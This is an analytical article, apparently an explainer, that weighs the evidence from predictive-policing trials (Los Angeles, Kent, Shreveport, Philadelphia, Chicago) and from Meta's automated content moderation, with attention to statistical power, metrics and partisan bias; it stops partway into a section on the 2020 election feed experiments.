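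The software uses a model from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. It divides the map into squares 150 m wide and gives each an expected rate of crime:

rate in square n at time t = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square. A crime at time tᵢ raises the rate at once, and the increase fades at a speed that depends on ω. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off. For each shift, the software picks the 20 squares with the highest rates, and the analyst picks 20 by judgment.

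The researchers first tested accuracy without letting patrols affect the score. In Kent, officers saw neither the software's forecasts nor the analyst's. In Southwest, a division of the Los Angeles police, the researchers scored each set of forecasts on days when officers had the other set. In Southwest, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the squares the software chose, against 2.1% for the analyst's. The figures were 9.8% against 6.8% in one of Kent's two divisions and 6.8% against 4.0% in the other. This is good evidence that the software forecast crime better than the analysts did.

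To test whether it prevented more crime, researchers randomly chose whose map officers would get on each of 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were supposed to spend their spare time in the marked squares. The researchers then estimated how burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars across the whole division changed with the minutes officers spent in those squares.

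Every 1,000 minutes of patrol using the software's map was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.14 to 1.82 fewer. For the analyst's map, the estimate was 0.47 fewer crimes, with an interval from 1.47 fewer to 0.54 more. At average patrol levels, the software's estimate equals a 7.4% reduction in crime, with an interval of about 1% to 14%. Mohler and colleagues report the 7.4% reduction in their abstract, alongside the statement that patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

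The software's 7.4% advantage is over no directed patrol at all, not over the analysts. Compared with the analysts' map, its advantage is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with an interval from about 1.8 fewer crimes to 0.8 more. The software's estimated effect is statistically significant and the analysts' isn't, but the difference between the two could easily be chance.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register that rates crime programs, makes this mistake. Its entry calls the 7.4% a significant reduction compared with patrols that followed analysts' predictions, and rates the program "Promising". CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a page in a research center's catalog of policing studies, lists the same trial as "Very Rigorous" and "Effective".

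Another problem with the 7.4% is that the random draw decided which map officers got, but not how many minutes they patrolled. Officers went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, so they may have had less time to go on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then be lower on heavily patrolled days even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing all the crimes on the days when each map was in use avoids this problem. In the Foothill division there were 346 crimes on the software's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. These figures don't show a benefit, though they are too noisy to rule out one of several percent.

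### Rare crimes in Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a seven-month trial of crime forecasts, and RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published an evaluation of it in 2014. The police matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to use the forecasts. All six had overtime money for extra operations against property crime. The forecast districts spent it on blocks where a statistical model gave at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month, while the control districts spent it where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts during the trial.

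The trial's early results were better than its overall result. In the first four months, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by an average of 35% relative to the controls, a statistically significant difference. These two districts shared a commander, and they had put two-officer cars on the forecast blocks and excused them from routine calls. But police hours on the program dropped by more than 60% between the start and the end of the trial, and the advantage disappeared. The third district used a different strategy and saw no significant change at any point. A supporter can judge the program by its first four months, while a critic can reply that even a failed trial will have some period that looks better than the rest.

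RAND's researchers offered three possible explanations: the trial was too small to detect an effect, the police did not carry out the plan, or the plan was wrong because forecasts add little to an ordinary map of recent crime. The small number of districts supports the first. With three pairs, the random draw could have come out in eight ways, so even if the forecast district had done better in every pair, luck alone would produce that result one time in eight. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less. Counting each month separately gives more data, but the months within a district are not independent. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), a summary by the Justice Department agency that paid for the trial and RAND's work, acknowledges that it is difficult to conclude whether forecasts are better than ordinary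 crime maps.

The same agency funded a larger trial in Philadelphia of software called HunchLab, which Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues described in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020). The researchers had no financial interest in the software, though one of them had been the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrols. They divided 20 police districts at random into four groups of five. For an eight-hour shift each day, the software marked three 500-foot-wide squares in each district. In one group, officers heard about the squares at roll call. A second group also had a marked police car that did little except patrol them, and a third had an unmarked car. The fourth group policed as usual and could not see the forecasts.

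The first phase covered property crime over three months in 2015. In and around the marked squares, districts with a marked car had 31% fewer crimes than the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% fewer to 78% more. The interval is so wide because very little crime happens in a few city blocks over eight hours. Police recorded only 68 property crimes in the forecast areas of all five control districts combined. The project's web page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, translates the 31% into about three fewer crimes per district over the three months. The other two groups did no better than the controls.

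The second phase covered violent crime, which was even rarer, with 24 cases in the control districts' forecast areas. Compared with the control districts, violent crime was 56% higher where officers only heard about the squares and 24% higher where they had a marked car. Ratcliffe and colleagues report that neither difference was significant.

The article on the Philadelphia experiment concludes that it "found reductions in property crime resulting from the marked car", but reports that these were not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* rates the program "Ineffective". It relies on the same article, but describes a fall in property crime in the marked-car districts and two increases in violent crime as statistically significant.

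### Two readings of "no significant effect"

Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, argue that the Philadelphia trial "worked practically, but not statistically". The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city between the trial's two phases. They blame low statistical power, meaning that the trial had a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size even if the effect was real. They worked through four alternative designs on paper, and only one, which used larger forecast areas, had acceptable power.

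By a rough calculation from the trial's published margin of error, if marked cars really do cut property crime by 31%, a trial like Philadelphia's would find a significant effect only about 12% of the time. For the trial to have an 80% chance, the usual target, the cars would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of property crime.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. A non-significant result had an 88% chance of occurring if the cars worked that well and a 95% chance if they did nothing, which gives a ratio of 0.93. A police chief who was 80% sure that the patrols worked should therefore now be 79% sure, and a critic who was 20% sure should be 19% sure. If the trial had had 80% power, the same result should have lowered the chief's confidence to 46%. People who cite the trial as proof of failure are wrong because, as others say, Philadelphia did not properly test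 marked cars.

But low power doesn't make the result a success either. "Worked practically" depends on taking the 31% at face value, when the data also fit a large increase in crime. A supporter who does that should explain why they don't also take the 56% rise in violence at face value. Ratcliffe and colleagues answer that violent crimes were so few that the percentages mean very little, which is true, but property crimes were few as well.

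The Shreveport trial raises a different disagreement, about what it was testing. Someone who wants to know whether forecasts *can* prevent crime will set aside the months when police had mostly stopped acting on them. A mayor deciding whether to pay for forecasts needs to know what officers will do with them, including losing interest after four months, so poor implementation is part of the result. Ratcliffe and colleagues took the mayor's view and counted every crime in the shift, even when the car had broken down or its crew had left to process an arrest, because other departments would have the same problems.

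### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave their district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people at high risk of becoming homicide victims. A model from the Illinois Institute of Technology had scored people by their links to past victims. Two people were linked if police had arrested them together, or had arrested each of them with the same third person. Officers then adjusted the list using police intelligence.

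Three of the RAND researchers who had worked on Shreveport evaluated the list in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), again with money from the National Institute of Justice. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with other arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this comparison group to resemble the people on the list in age, criminal record and other respects. Over the next year, the two groups did not differ significantly in their chance of being shot or killed, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

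| Evaluation | Comparator | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (Mohler and colleagues) | Analyst's map | 0.51 fewer crimes per 1,000 patrol minutes | 1.8 fewer to 0.8 more |
| Philadelphia, marked cars (Ratcliffe and colleagues) | Usual patrols | 31% fewer property crimes | 73% fewer to 78% more |
| Chicago, being shot (Saunders and colleagues) | Similar arrestees | 20% lower odds | 63% lower to 75% higher |
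| Chicago, being killed (Saunders and colleagues) | Similar arrestees | 4% higher odds | 72% lower to almost 4 times as high |
| Chicago, arrest for a shooting (Saunders and colleagues) | Similar arrestees | 2.88 times the odds | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

The intervals are too wide to tell whether the list changed people's risk of becoming victims, although Saunders and colleagues conclude that it did not. The result for arrests is also fragile, because it comes from nine people on the list and five in the matched group, and arrests were one of five outcomes tested. If the effect is real, the list may have helped police solve shootings, or the extra attention may have provoked shootings. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues considered the first explanation more likely but could not rule out the second.

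The program was barely carried out as a prevention effort. Commanders got little guidance about what to do with the names on the list, and nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the progress presentations the researchers watched. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on the list.

Homicides in Chicago were already falling before the list came out, like the sepsis deaths in the hospital example, so the citywide figures could have misled anyone who stopped at the first result. After the list came out, the city had 3.9 fewer homicides a month than expected from the earlier pattern, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.6. Saunders and colleagues then reran the analysis as though the list had come out in each month from October 2012 to March 2013. Each of these fictitious launches seemed to produce an even larger drop.

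Each side can cite a different figure for the list's accuracy. Three of the 426 people on the list died by homicide within a year, a rate about 230 times that of residents with no criminal record. But Chicago had 405 homicides that year, so more than 99% of the victims were not on it.

### When patrols make a forecast look wrong

Accuracy is even harder to judge when police act on a forecast. Suppose the software flags 100 places where 10 crimes would happen if police stayed away. If police patrol all 100 and deter nothing, the forecast scores 10 hits. If they deter 8 of the crimes, it scores 2, so effective patrols make the forecast look much less accurate. A bad forecast could also score 2, if only 2 crimes were coming in the 100 places it flagged and patrols deterred neither.

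Police can tell these cases apart by withholding patrols from a random half of the flagged places. In the program that works, there should be about 5 crimes in the half without patrols and about 1 in the half with them. With the bad forecast and useless patrols, there should be about 1 in each half. The number of crimes in the half without patrols shows how good the forecast is, and the difference between the halves shows how much crime the patrols prevent. With numbers this small, police would need to repeat the exercise over many shifts.

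The Los Angeles trial allows a comparison of this kind in Southwest. There, 4.7% of crimes fell in the software's squares on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected such a fall if patrols were deterring crime. But the difference is between 46 crimes and 38, which could easily be chance.

*Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), by the news organization The Markup, is the best-known attack on the software's accuracy. It examined 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a success rate below 0.5%. ArnoldIT's *Predictive Analytics and Law Enforcement* (2023), a blog post about the investigation, gives success rates of 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

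The Markup analyzed forecasts for places that the police had not patrolled, so defenders of the software can't argue that patrols had scared the criminals away. According to ArnoldIT, Plainfield's officers hardly used the software.

A better reply is that half a percent means little without a comparator. The Markup counted the share of forecasts that came true, whereas the Los Angeles researchers counted the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast square. By The Markup's measure, the software's success rate in Southwest was about 1% (46 crimes in about 4,700 squares), and the analyst's was about 0.4%. Plainfield's forecasts did worse than the same company's forecasts in Los Angeles, but about as well as a trained analyst there. They were also harder to get right, since each had to name the type of crime, while a Los Angeles square counted as a success if any of three types occurred in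 it. A Plainfield analyst with a list of last month's burglaries might still have done better.

This reply counters the charge that the software is uniquely bad, but it doesn't show that it is useful. An officer who went to 200 of these places would, on average, find a matching crime at no more than one of them, and ArnoldIT puts the first year's subscription at $20,500. It is also unclear how typical Plainfield was. The reporters asked 38 departments for data, and Al-Sibai notes in *Minority Report* that only Plainfield's was willing to provide it.

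### Racial bias is a separate question

A program could prevent burglaries and still be unjust, so a trial that counts burglaries cannot settle the argument about race. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people used drugs all over the city, but police had recorded most of the offenses in a few poorer, largely non-white neighborhoods. In the simulation, the algorithm sent patrols back to those neighborhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Real patrols would probably then have recorded more drug crime there, which would have led the algorithm to predict even more.

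Arrests during the Los Angeles trial seem to support the opposite conclusion. The racial and ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the software's predictions and days when they used the analyst's. Police made more arrests in the squares the software selected, but more crime happened there too, and arrests were lower or unchanged after adjusting for crime.

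Both findings can be true. Police discover most drug offenses by looking for them, so the record depends heavily on where they look. The Los Angeles software forecast burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report. Lum and Isaac also compared simulated patrols with an estimate of where people used drugs, while the Los Angeles figures compare the software with an analyst. If the software and the analyst sent officers to the same kinds of neighborhood, the arrests would look alike no matter how unfair the existing pattern was.

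How biased Chicago's list looks depends on what it is compared with. About 77% of the people on it were African-American, as were about 78% of the larger pool of arrestees with links to homicide victims. A reviewer who compares the list with that pool will see no added bias, while one who compares it with the city's population will see a list that reproduces whatever bias went into the arrests.

Better trials could make this problem more pressing. Taylor and Ratcliffe found that larger forecast areas would give a trial enough statistical power, but police would then direct extra patrols at more of the community. They ask how researchers should account for social justice when measuring effectiveness, and do not claim to have an answer.

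### Who changed course

Kent, which had hosted some of the accuracy tests, is the clearest case of a police force acting on results. It stopped using PredPol in 2018, and a senior officer said that the software had a good record of forecasting crime but that it was harder to show that the force had used the forecasts to reduce crime. That also fairly summarizes the Los Angeles evidence. The Los Angeles police gave up PredPol too, but amid a public outcry, and CrimeSolutions still rates the program "Promising".

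In Chicago, the developers were on the fourth version of their model when Saunders and colleagues published their evaluation of the first. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer list became involved in gun violence within 18 months. A supporter could therefore accept every number in the evaluation and still dismiss it because the software was no longer in use. But the new figure measures accuracy and doesn't address Saunders and colleagues' main criticism, that police had no plan for what to do with the names.

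Recent policy has treated predictions about people differently from predictions about places. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits, but the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. In August 2025 the British government announced funding for an AI-based map that would make such forecasts for England and Wales, and it wants the map working by 2030.

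Researchers can recheck some of the older results because Ratcliffe and Taylor have placed the Philadelphia data in a research archive (*Policing Predicted Crime Areas*, 2025) and The Markup has published its code and data for Plainfield.

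## Automated content moderation

Content moderation means removing posts that break a platform's rules or showing them to fewer people. The largest platforms rely on software for much of it. A social media company writes the rules, runs the software that enforces them, and judges which posts count as violations. Outsiders can rarely recheck its figures the way they can recheck Plainfield's forecasts. Since 2021 people have argued about whether Facebook's software catches enough hate speech, and since 2025 they have also argued about what happened when the company set the software to do less.

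### Three figures from Facebook

In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, in an article excerpted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In March 2021, Facebook employees estimated that the posts their automated systems removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech. A senior engineer had put the figure at 2% in 2019, and thought that getting past 10–20% would be very difficult without a major change of strategy.

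Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied within days in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He wrote that, of the hate speech the company removed, software now found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when Facebook began publishing the figure. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of the content people viewed, down by almost half in nine months.

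These figures can all be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose people write 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400 of them, 388 of which its software found first. Suppose also that each hateful post gets 100 views, even if Facebook later removes it, and that content of all kinds gets 2 billion views in total.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 388 found by software first, out of 400 removed | 97% |
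| Removal | 400 removed, out of 10,000 hateful posts | 4% |
| Prevalence | 1 million views of hateful posts, out of 2 billion views | 0.05% |

The detection rate leaves out the 9,600 posts that stayed up. It can also rise without Facebook removing more posts. If users report 100 of the 400 removed posts before the software finds them, the detection rate is 75%. If Facebook then makes its reporting form more tedious and users report only 12 first, the rate rises to 97%, even though Facebook removes the same 400 posts.

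Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), the company had two years earlier deliberately made it harder to report posts, and an author of one internal report thought it "may have moved the needle too far". A spokesman said that Facebook had since removed some of the obstacles. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, told the Wall Street Journal that Facebook did not answer when his group asked for the numerator and denominator behind the company's claims.

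The removal figure is more informative, but it is an estimate. According to Ars Technica, Facebook ran its tools on a sample of posts, had human moderators check the results, and extrapolated them to the whole platform. The figure also varied a lot from place to place. In Afghanistan, where the company had no dictionary of slurs in the local languages, it estimated that it identified only 0.23% of hate speech.

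### What a fall in prevalence leaves open

Rosen conceded that the detection rate leaves out whatever Facebook misses, and asked people to judge the company by prevalence. There is a good case for prevalence because it measures what users see, so a hateful post with a million views counts for more than one with three. It also reflects demotion, which the removal figure leaves out. When Facebook's software rated a post as probably hateful, but not with enough certainty to remove it, the company could show it to fewer people. If demotion cut the views of each hateful post from 200 to 100, prevalence would halve from 0.1% to 0.05%, while the removal figure would stay at 4%. Critics who took the leaked 3–5% as the software's whole effect were therefore also mistaken.

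But prevalence can also halve for reasons unrelated to the software. If people still viewed hateful posts a million times, but total views rose from 1 billion to 2 billion, the figure would fall from 0.1% to 0.05% with no improvement in moderation. People may also have posted less hate after the American election of November 2020. Rosen wrote that Facebook could attribute "a significant portion" of the drop to better AI, but he did not estimate what prevalence would have been with the old systems. He also promised an audit by the accounting firm EY, but an audit can confirm that the company calculated prevalence correctly without establishing why it fell.

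A platform could test a filter by switching it off for a random group of users. Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, let researchers run two trials of this general kind with 200,000 users, and the resulting paper's title states the finding: *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). Whether a filter appears to work can therefore depend on whether the outcome measured is what people see or how they behave.

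Outsiders can at least estimate the removal rate by labeling posts themselves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) did this for Twitter, using large-scale manual labeling under the company's own rules. It also simulated combinations of software and human reviewers to see whether hate speech stayed up because the technology was inadequate or because of how the company chose to spend its moderation budget. The leaked 3–5% could reflect either cause. Facebook's managers worried about removing too much, and insiders told the Journal that engineers therefore trained models to avoid wrongful removals, which let more hate speech through.

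### The change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would moderate less. Meta ended its American fact-checking program in favor of Community Notes, in which users write corrections to each other's posts. Its software would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, but Meta would mostly wait for users to report milder ones and would require more confidence before removing anything. The company also stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds.

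At the same time, Meta relaxed the hate speech rule itself worldwide. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists content that Meta had banned and now allowed, such as describing women as household objects.

A comparison of Meta's platforms before and after January 2025 measures the combined effect of these changes and everything else that happened that month. Someone could reasonably like one change and dislike another. The digital rights group EFF (2025) first welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ users. Within days, after looking at the new hate speech rule, EFF condemned any policy change aimed at enabling hate toward vulnerable people.

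Meta's own assessment focused on mistakes. According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and by the end of March the company had halved mistakes in the United States. By August, the reduction was more than 75%, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

It is hard to know how impressive that is, because a company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it removes 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure, and Meta began publishing it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the averages were about 91% and 92%,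 according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are worldwide, so they can't confirm the American claim. Precision also leaves out violating posts that stayed up, which the leaked estimate was meant to measure in 2021.

Meta relied on prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, to show that it wasn't missing more of that content. In early 2025 it reported that prevalence was largely unchanged, except for two small increases on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Engadget used the same numbers but put the increases in its headline, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and accused Meta of spinning the results as a victory.

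Hate speech could have increased by the old rule even though its prevalence was "unchanged", because prevalence counts only content that breaks the rules and Meta had changed the rules. Suppose users used to see 100 posts an hour that broke the old rule and now see 140, but the new rule permits 40 of those. Meta would still correctly count 100, while a user who objects to all 140 would also be correct to say that hate had gone up by 40%.

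### How Meta explains its own numbers

Trends in violent and graphic content are hard to interpret because Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label its samples. On Facebook, prevalence reached 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed that quarter's increase largely to the new labeling. Prevalence then fell to 0.15–0.16% and rose again to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026, about three times the level before the policy change. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that tripling is real. Meta could resolve this by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

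In these reports, Meta tends to credit improvements to its technology and attribute setbacks to other causes. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credited the fall in violent content at the end of 2025 to adjustments in Meta's detection technology, but attributed a rise in nudity on Instagram to the new labeling. In the next report, Meta credited a fall in nudity on Facebook to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and blamed a rise in violent content on "real world events". Any of these explanations may be correct, and wars do produce violent videos, but outside events could also explain some of the improvements. Meta made an exception in early 2025, when it admitted that its efforts to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in violent content.

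Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models decide which posts to remove and which sampled posts count as violations, any kind of violating post that both models miss will stay up and go uncounted, and prevalence would no longer be ground truth. Meta could limit this problem by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's label.

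### Counts from outside the company

Early in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, predicted that Meta's changes could put 277 million more harmful posts a year on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. CCDH based the prediction on an estimate that the changes would affect 97% of Meta's enforcement in the areas concerned. That appears to be the detection figure again, which can't support the prediction because users might have reported some of the posts that software found first. CCDH also seems to have assumed that the software would stop looking for such posts altogether.

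In June 2026, CCDH published a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and the six months after Meta reduced content moderation. CCDH used OpenAI's language models to identify abusive comments. The results reported in Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* and Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) look terrible for Meta. Abusive comments more than tripled, from 24,000 to 78,000, and threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

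However, the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the abuse looks less severe as a share of all comments.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

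The share of comments containing abuse rose by about 28%, not 200%. Threats and hateful comments each rose by roughly 70% as a share of the total, and bullying did not rise.

Which column matters depends on the question. Four times as many threats matter to a congresswoman even if she also gets more friendly comments. Meta had also decided to recommend more political posts, which probably brought in some of the extra comments, so anyone judging the whole January package should count them as part of its effect. Someone who wants to know whether the reduced use of moderation software let more abuse through should use the rates. Even those don't isolate the software's effect, since a new president took office in the same month. Comments on the same politicians' posts on another platform would have been a useful comparison. However, CCDH's "before" period was also politically tense, as it included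 the end of a presidential campaign.

In CCDH's manual checks, the software it used to classify comments was about 79% accurate. If the software was wrong equally often in both periods, the trend would still hold, but small differences in the rates deserve little weight. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a register of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the study as evidence of a "causal link". Meta replied that, according to its own data, the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. That doesn't refute CCDH's finding, because comments on 100 politicians' pages are a tiny part of what Facebook users see.

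Other critics asked users directly. Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025), in *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, surveyed 7,032 people and found that 72% thought harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January. Three campaigning organizations, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, recruited the respondents from their own audiences, and Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't generalize to all of Meta's users. They also mentioned the "rollbacks" to respondents in at least one question. The testimonies are good evidence that some people suffered serious abuse and that reporting it didn't help them, but poor evidence about the trend, since nobody had asked the same people the same questions in 2024.

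*How Meta's new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* did measure a trend, in 230,094 Facebook posts containing words such as "woman" and "men". After the policy change, average toxicity was 30–40% higher than in November 2024. But it had begun to rise in mid-December, three weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement, and it peaked over the holidays. The analysis suggests that users may have anticipated the new policy, because a Meta executive had complained in early December about mistaken removals. That's possible, but it seems unlikely that many users who post insults follow Meta executives' remarks. As with the fictitious launch dates in Chicago, an effect that appears before its supposed cause suggests that other factors were involved.

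Meta's own removal figures are the clearest evidence that enforcement fell. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* describes a hearing of an Australian royal commission in July 2026. Meta had acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. When asked for a plausible explanation, Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, answered, "I truly don't know". The narrower rule, the reduced use of software and fewer mistaken removals could each account for part of the drop. In April, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had said that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content the League's researchers reported. This tests how Meta handles reports, which its new system relies on most, but the researchers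 chose the posts and decided which were hateful.

### Language models take over from reviewers

In 2026 Meta again began using much more automation, this time to replace people. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that by June language models had taken over about half of review requests from human reviewers, and that Meta wanted to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

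Some of Meta's employees disagree. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes interviews that The Guardian published in November, in which employees called the transition a "mess." They said that the software misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users can hardly reach the "skeleton teams." Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the employees may be worried about their jobs and Meta saves money by replacing reviewers. The company's and the employees' claims could also both be true. Results could be much worse in some languages despite an average improvement of 13%, and a test of single decisions doesn't measure how long it takes to reverse a bad one. Software can also make the same mistake many times at once. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of Meta's wrongful removals.

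### When one side gets punished more

The mistakes that caused the most anger in autumn 2026 involved politics. In October the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, whom Lula later defeated. The evidence, according to Wallace, included an automatic translation that turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with his opponent's. Meta blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said that it was the one Meta had treated unfairly.

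Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical fault can easily hurt one side more, as the translation did, without anyone at Meta intending it. Meta could test for unequal treatment by running the same posts through its systems with the candidates' names swapped. The two sides might still disagree about the verdict, since Meta was defending its intentions and the court had ordered it to treat the candidates equally.

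In the United States, suspicion of bias has come more often from the right, and the usual evidence is that platforms suspend more conservatives. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts on each side, and a platform suspends 100 on the right and 25 on the left. The platform is neutral if 200 accounts on the right and 50 on the left broke the rules and it caught half of each group. It is badly biased if 100 accounts on each side broke the rules and it suspended all of those on the right but only a quarter of those on the left. The suspension record is the same in both cases, so whether people find it damning will depend on whether they already suspected bias.

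Separating these cases requires a measure of how each side behaved, made by someone other than the platform. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a measure in a sample of 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Because conservatives might object to fact-checkers and journalists deciding which sites are low-quality, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone, and the difference in sharing remained.

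Mosleh and colleagues concluded that a neutral policy against misinformation would still have suspended more conservatives. This makes the suspension gap weak evidence of bias, but it doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral. The researchers could not see why Twitter suspended each account, and a company could have good grounds for unequal suspensions and still be somewhat prejudiced.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) reached a similar result with Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where a note needs support from users who normally disagree. Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Users choose which posts to write notes about, so these posts aren't a random sample either, but the result does answer the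 complaint that liberal fact-checkers produced the earlier findings.

### Agreeing on the facts

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about moderation only because they disagree about which posts are false. If so, better fact-checking might eventually settle the argument. They showed members of both parties false headlines, some of which suited their own party and some the other, and asked whether each was accurate, whether a platform should remove it, and whether removing it would be censorship.

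Appel and colleagues tested three explanations for partisan disagreement over content moderation. Partisans may disagree about what is false (a "fact gap"), want to keep falsehoods that help their own side ("party promotion"), or differ in principle on whether falsehoods should be removed at all (a "preference gap"). They found some party promotion among Democrats and a large preference gap. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship.

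The partisan gap is smaller than political speeches suggest. In the survey behind *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, most respondents chose to remove false posts on all four topics, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. But partisan differences remained among people with accurate beliefs about the topic. A perfectly accurate system would therefore still leave many Republicans thinking it removed too much and many Democrats thinking it removed too little. Meta's reports on its mistakes can't resolve that disagreement, because a removal can be correct under the rules even if a reader thinks the rules should forbid it.

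### The 2020 election experiments

Platforms also use software to rank the posts people see, and studies of its effect on politics are far better than any on removal. Before the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that randomly assigned consenting users to different versions of their feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months from late September. The control group kept the usual algorithm, which ranks posts by predicted interest.

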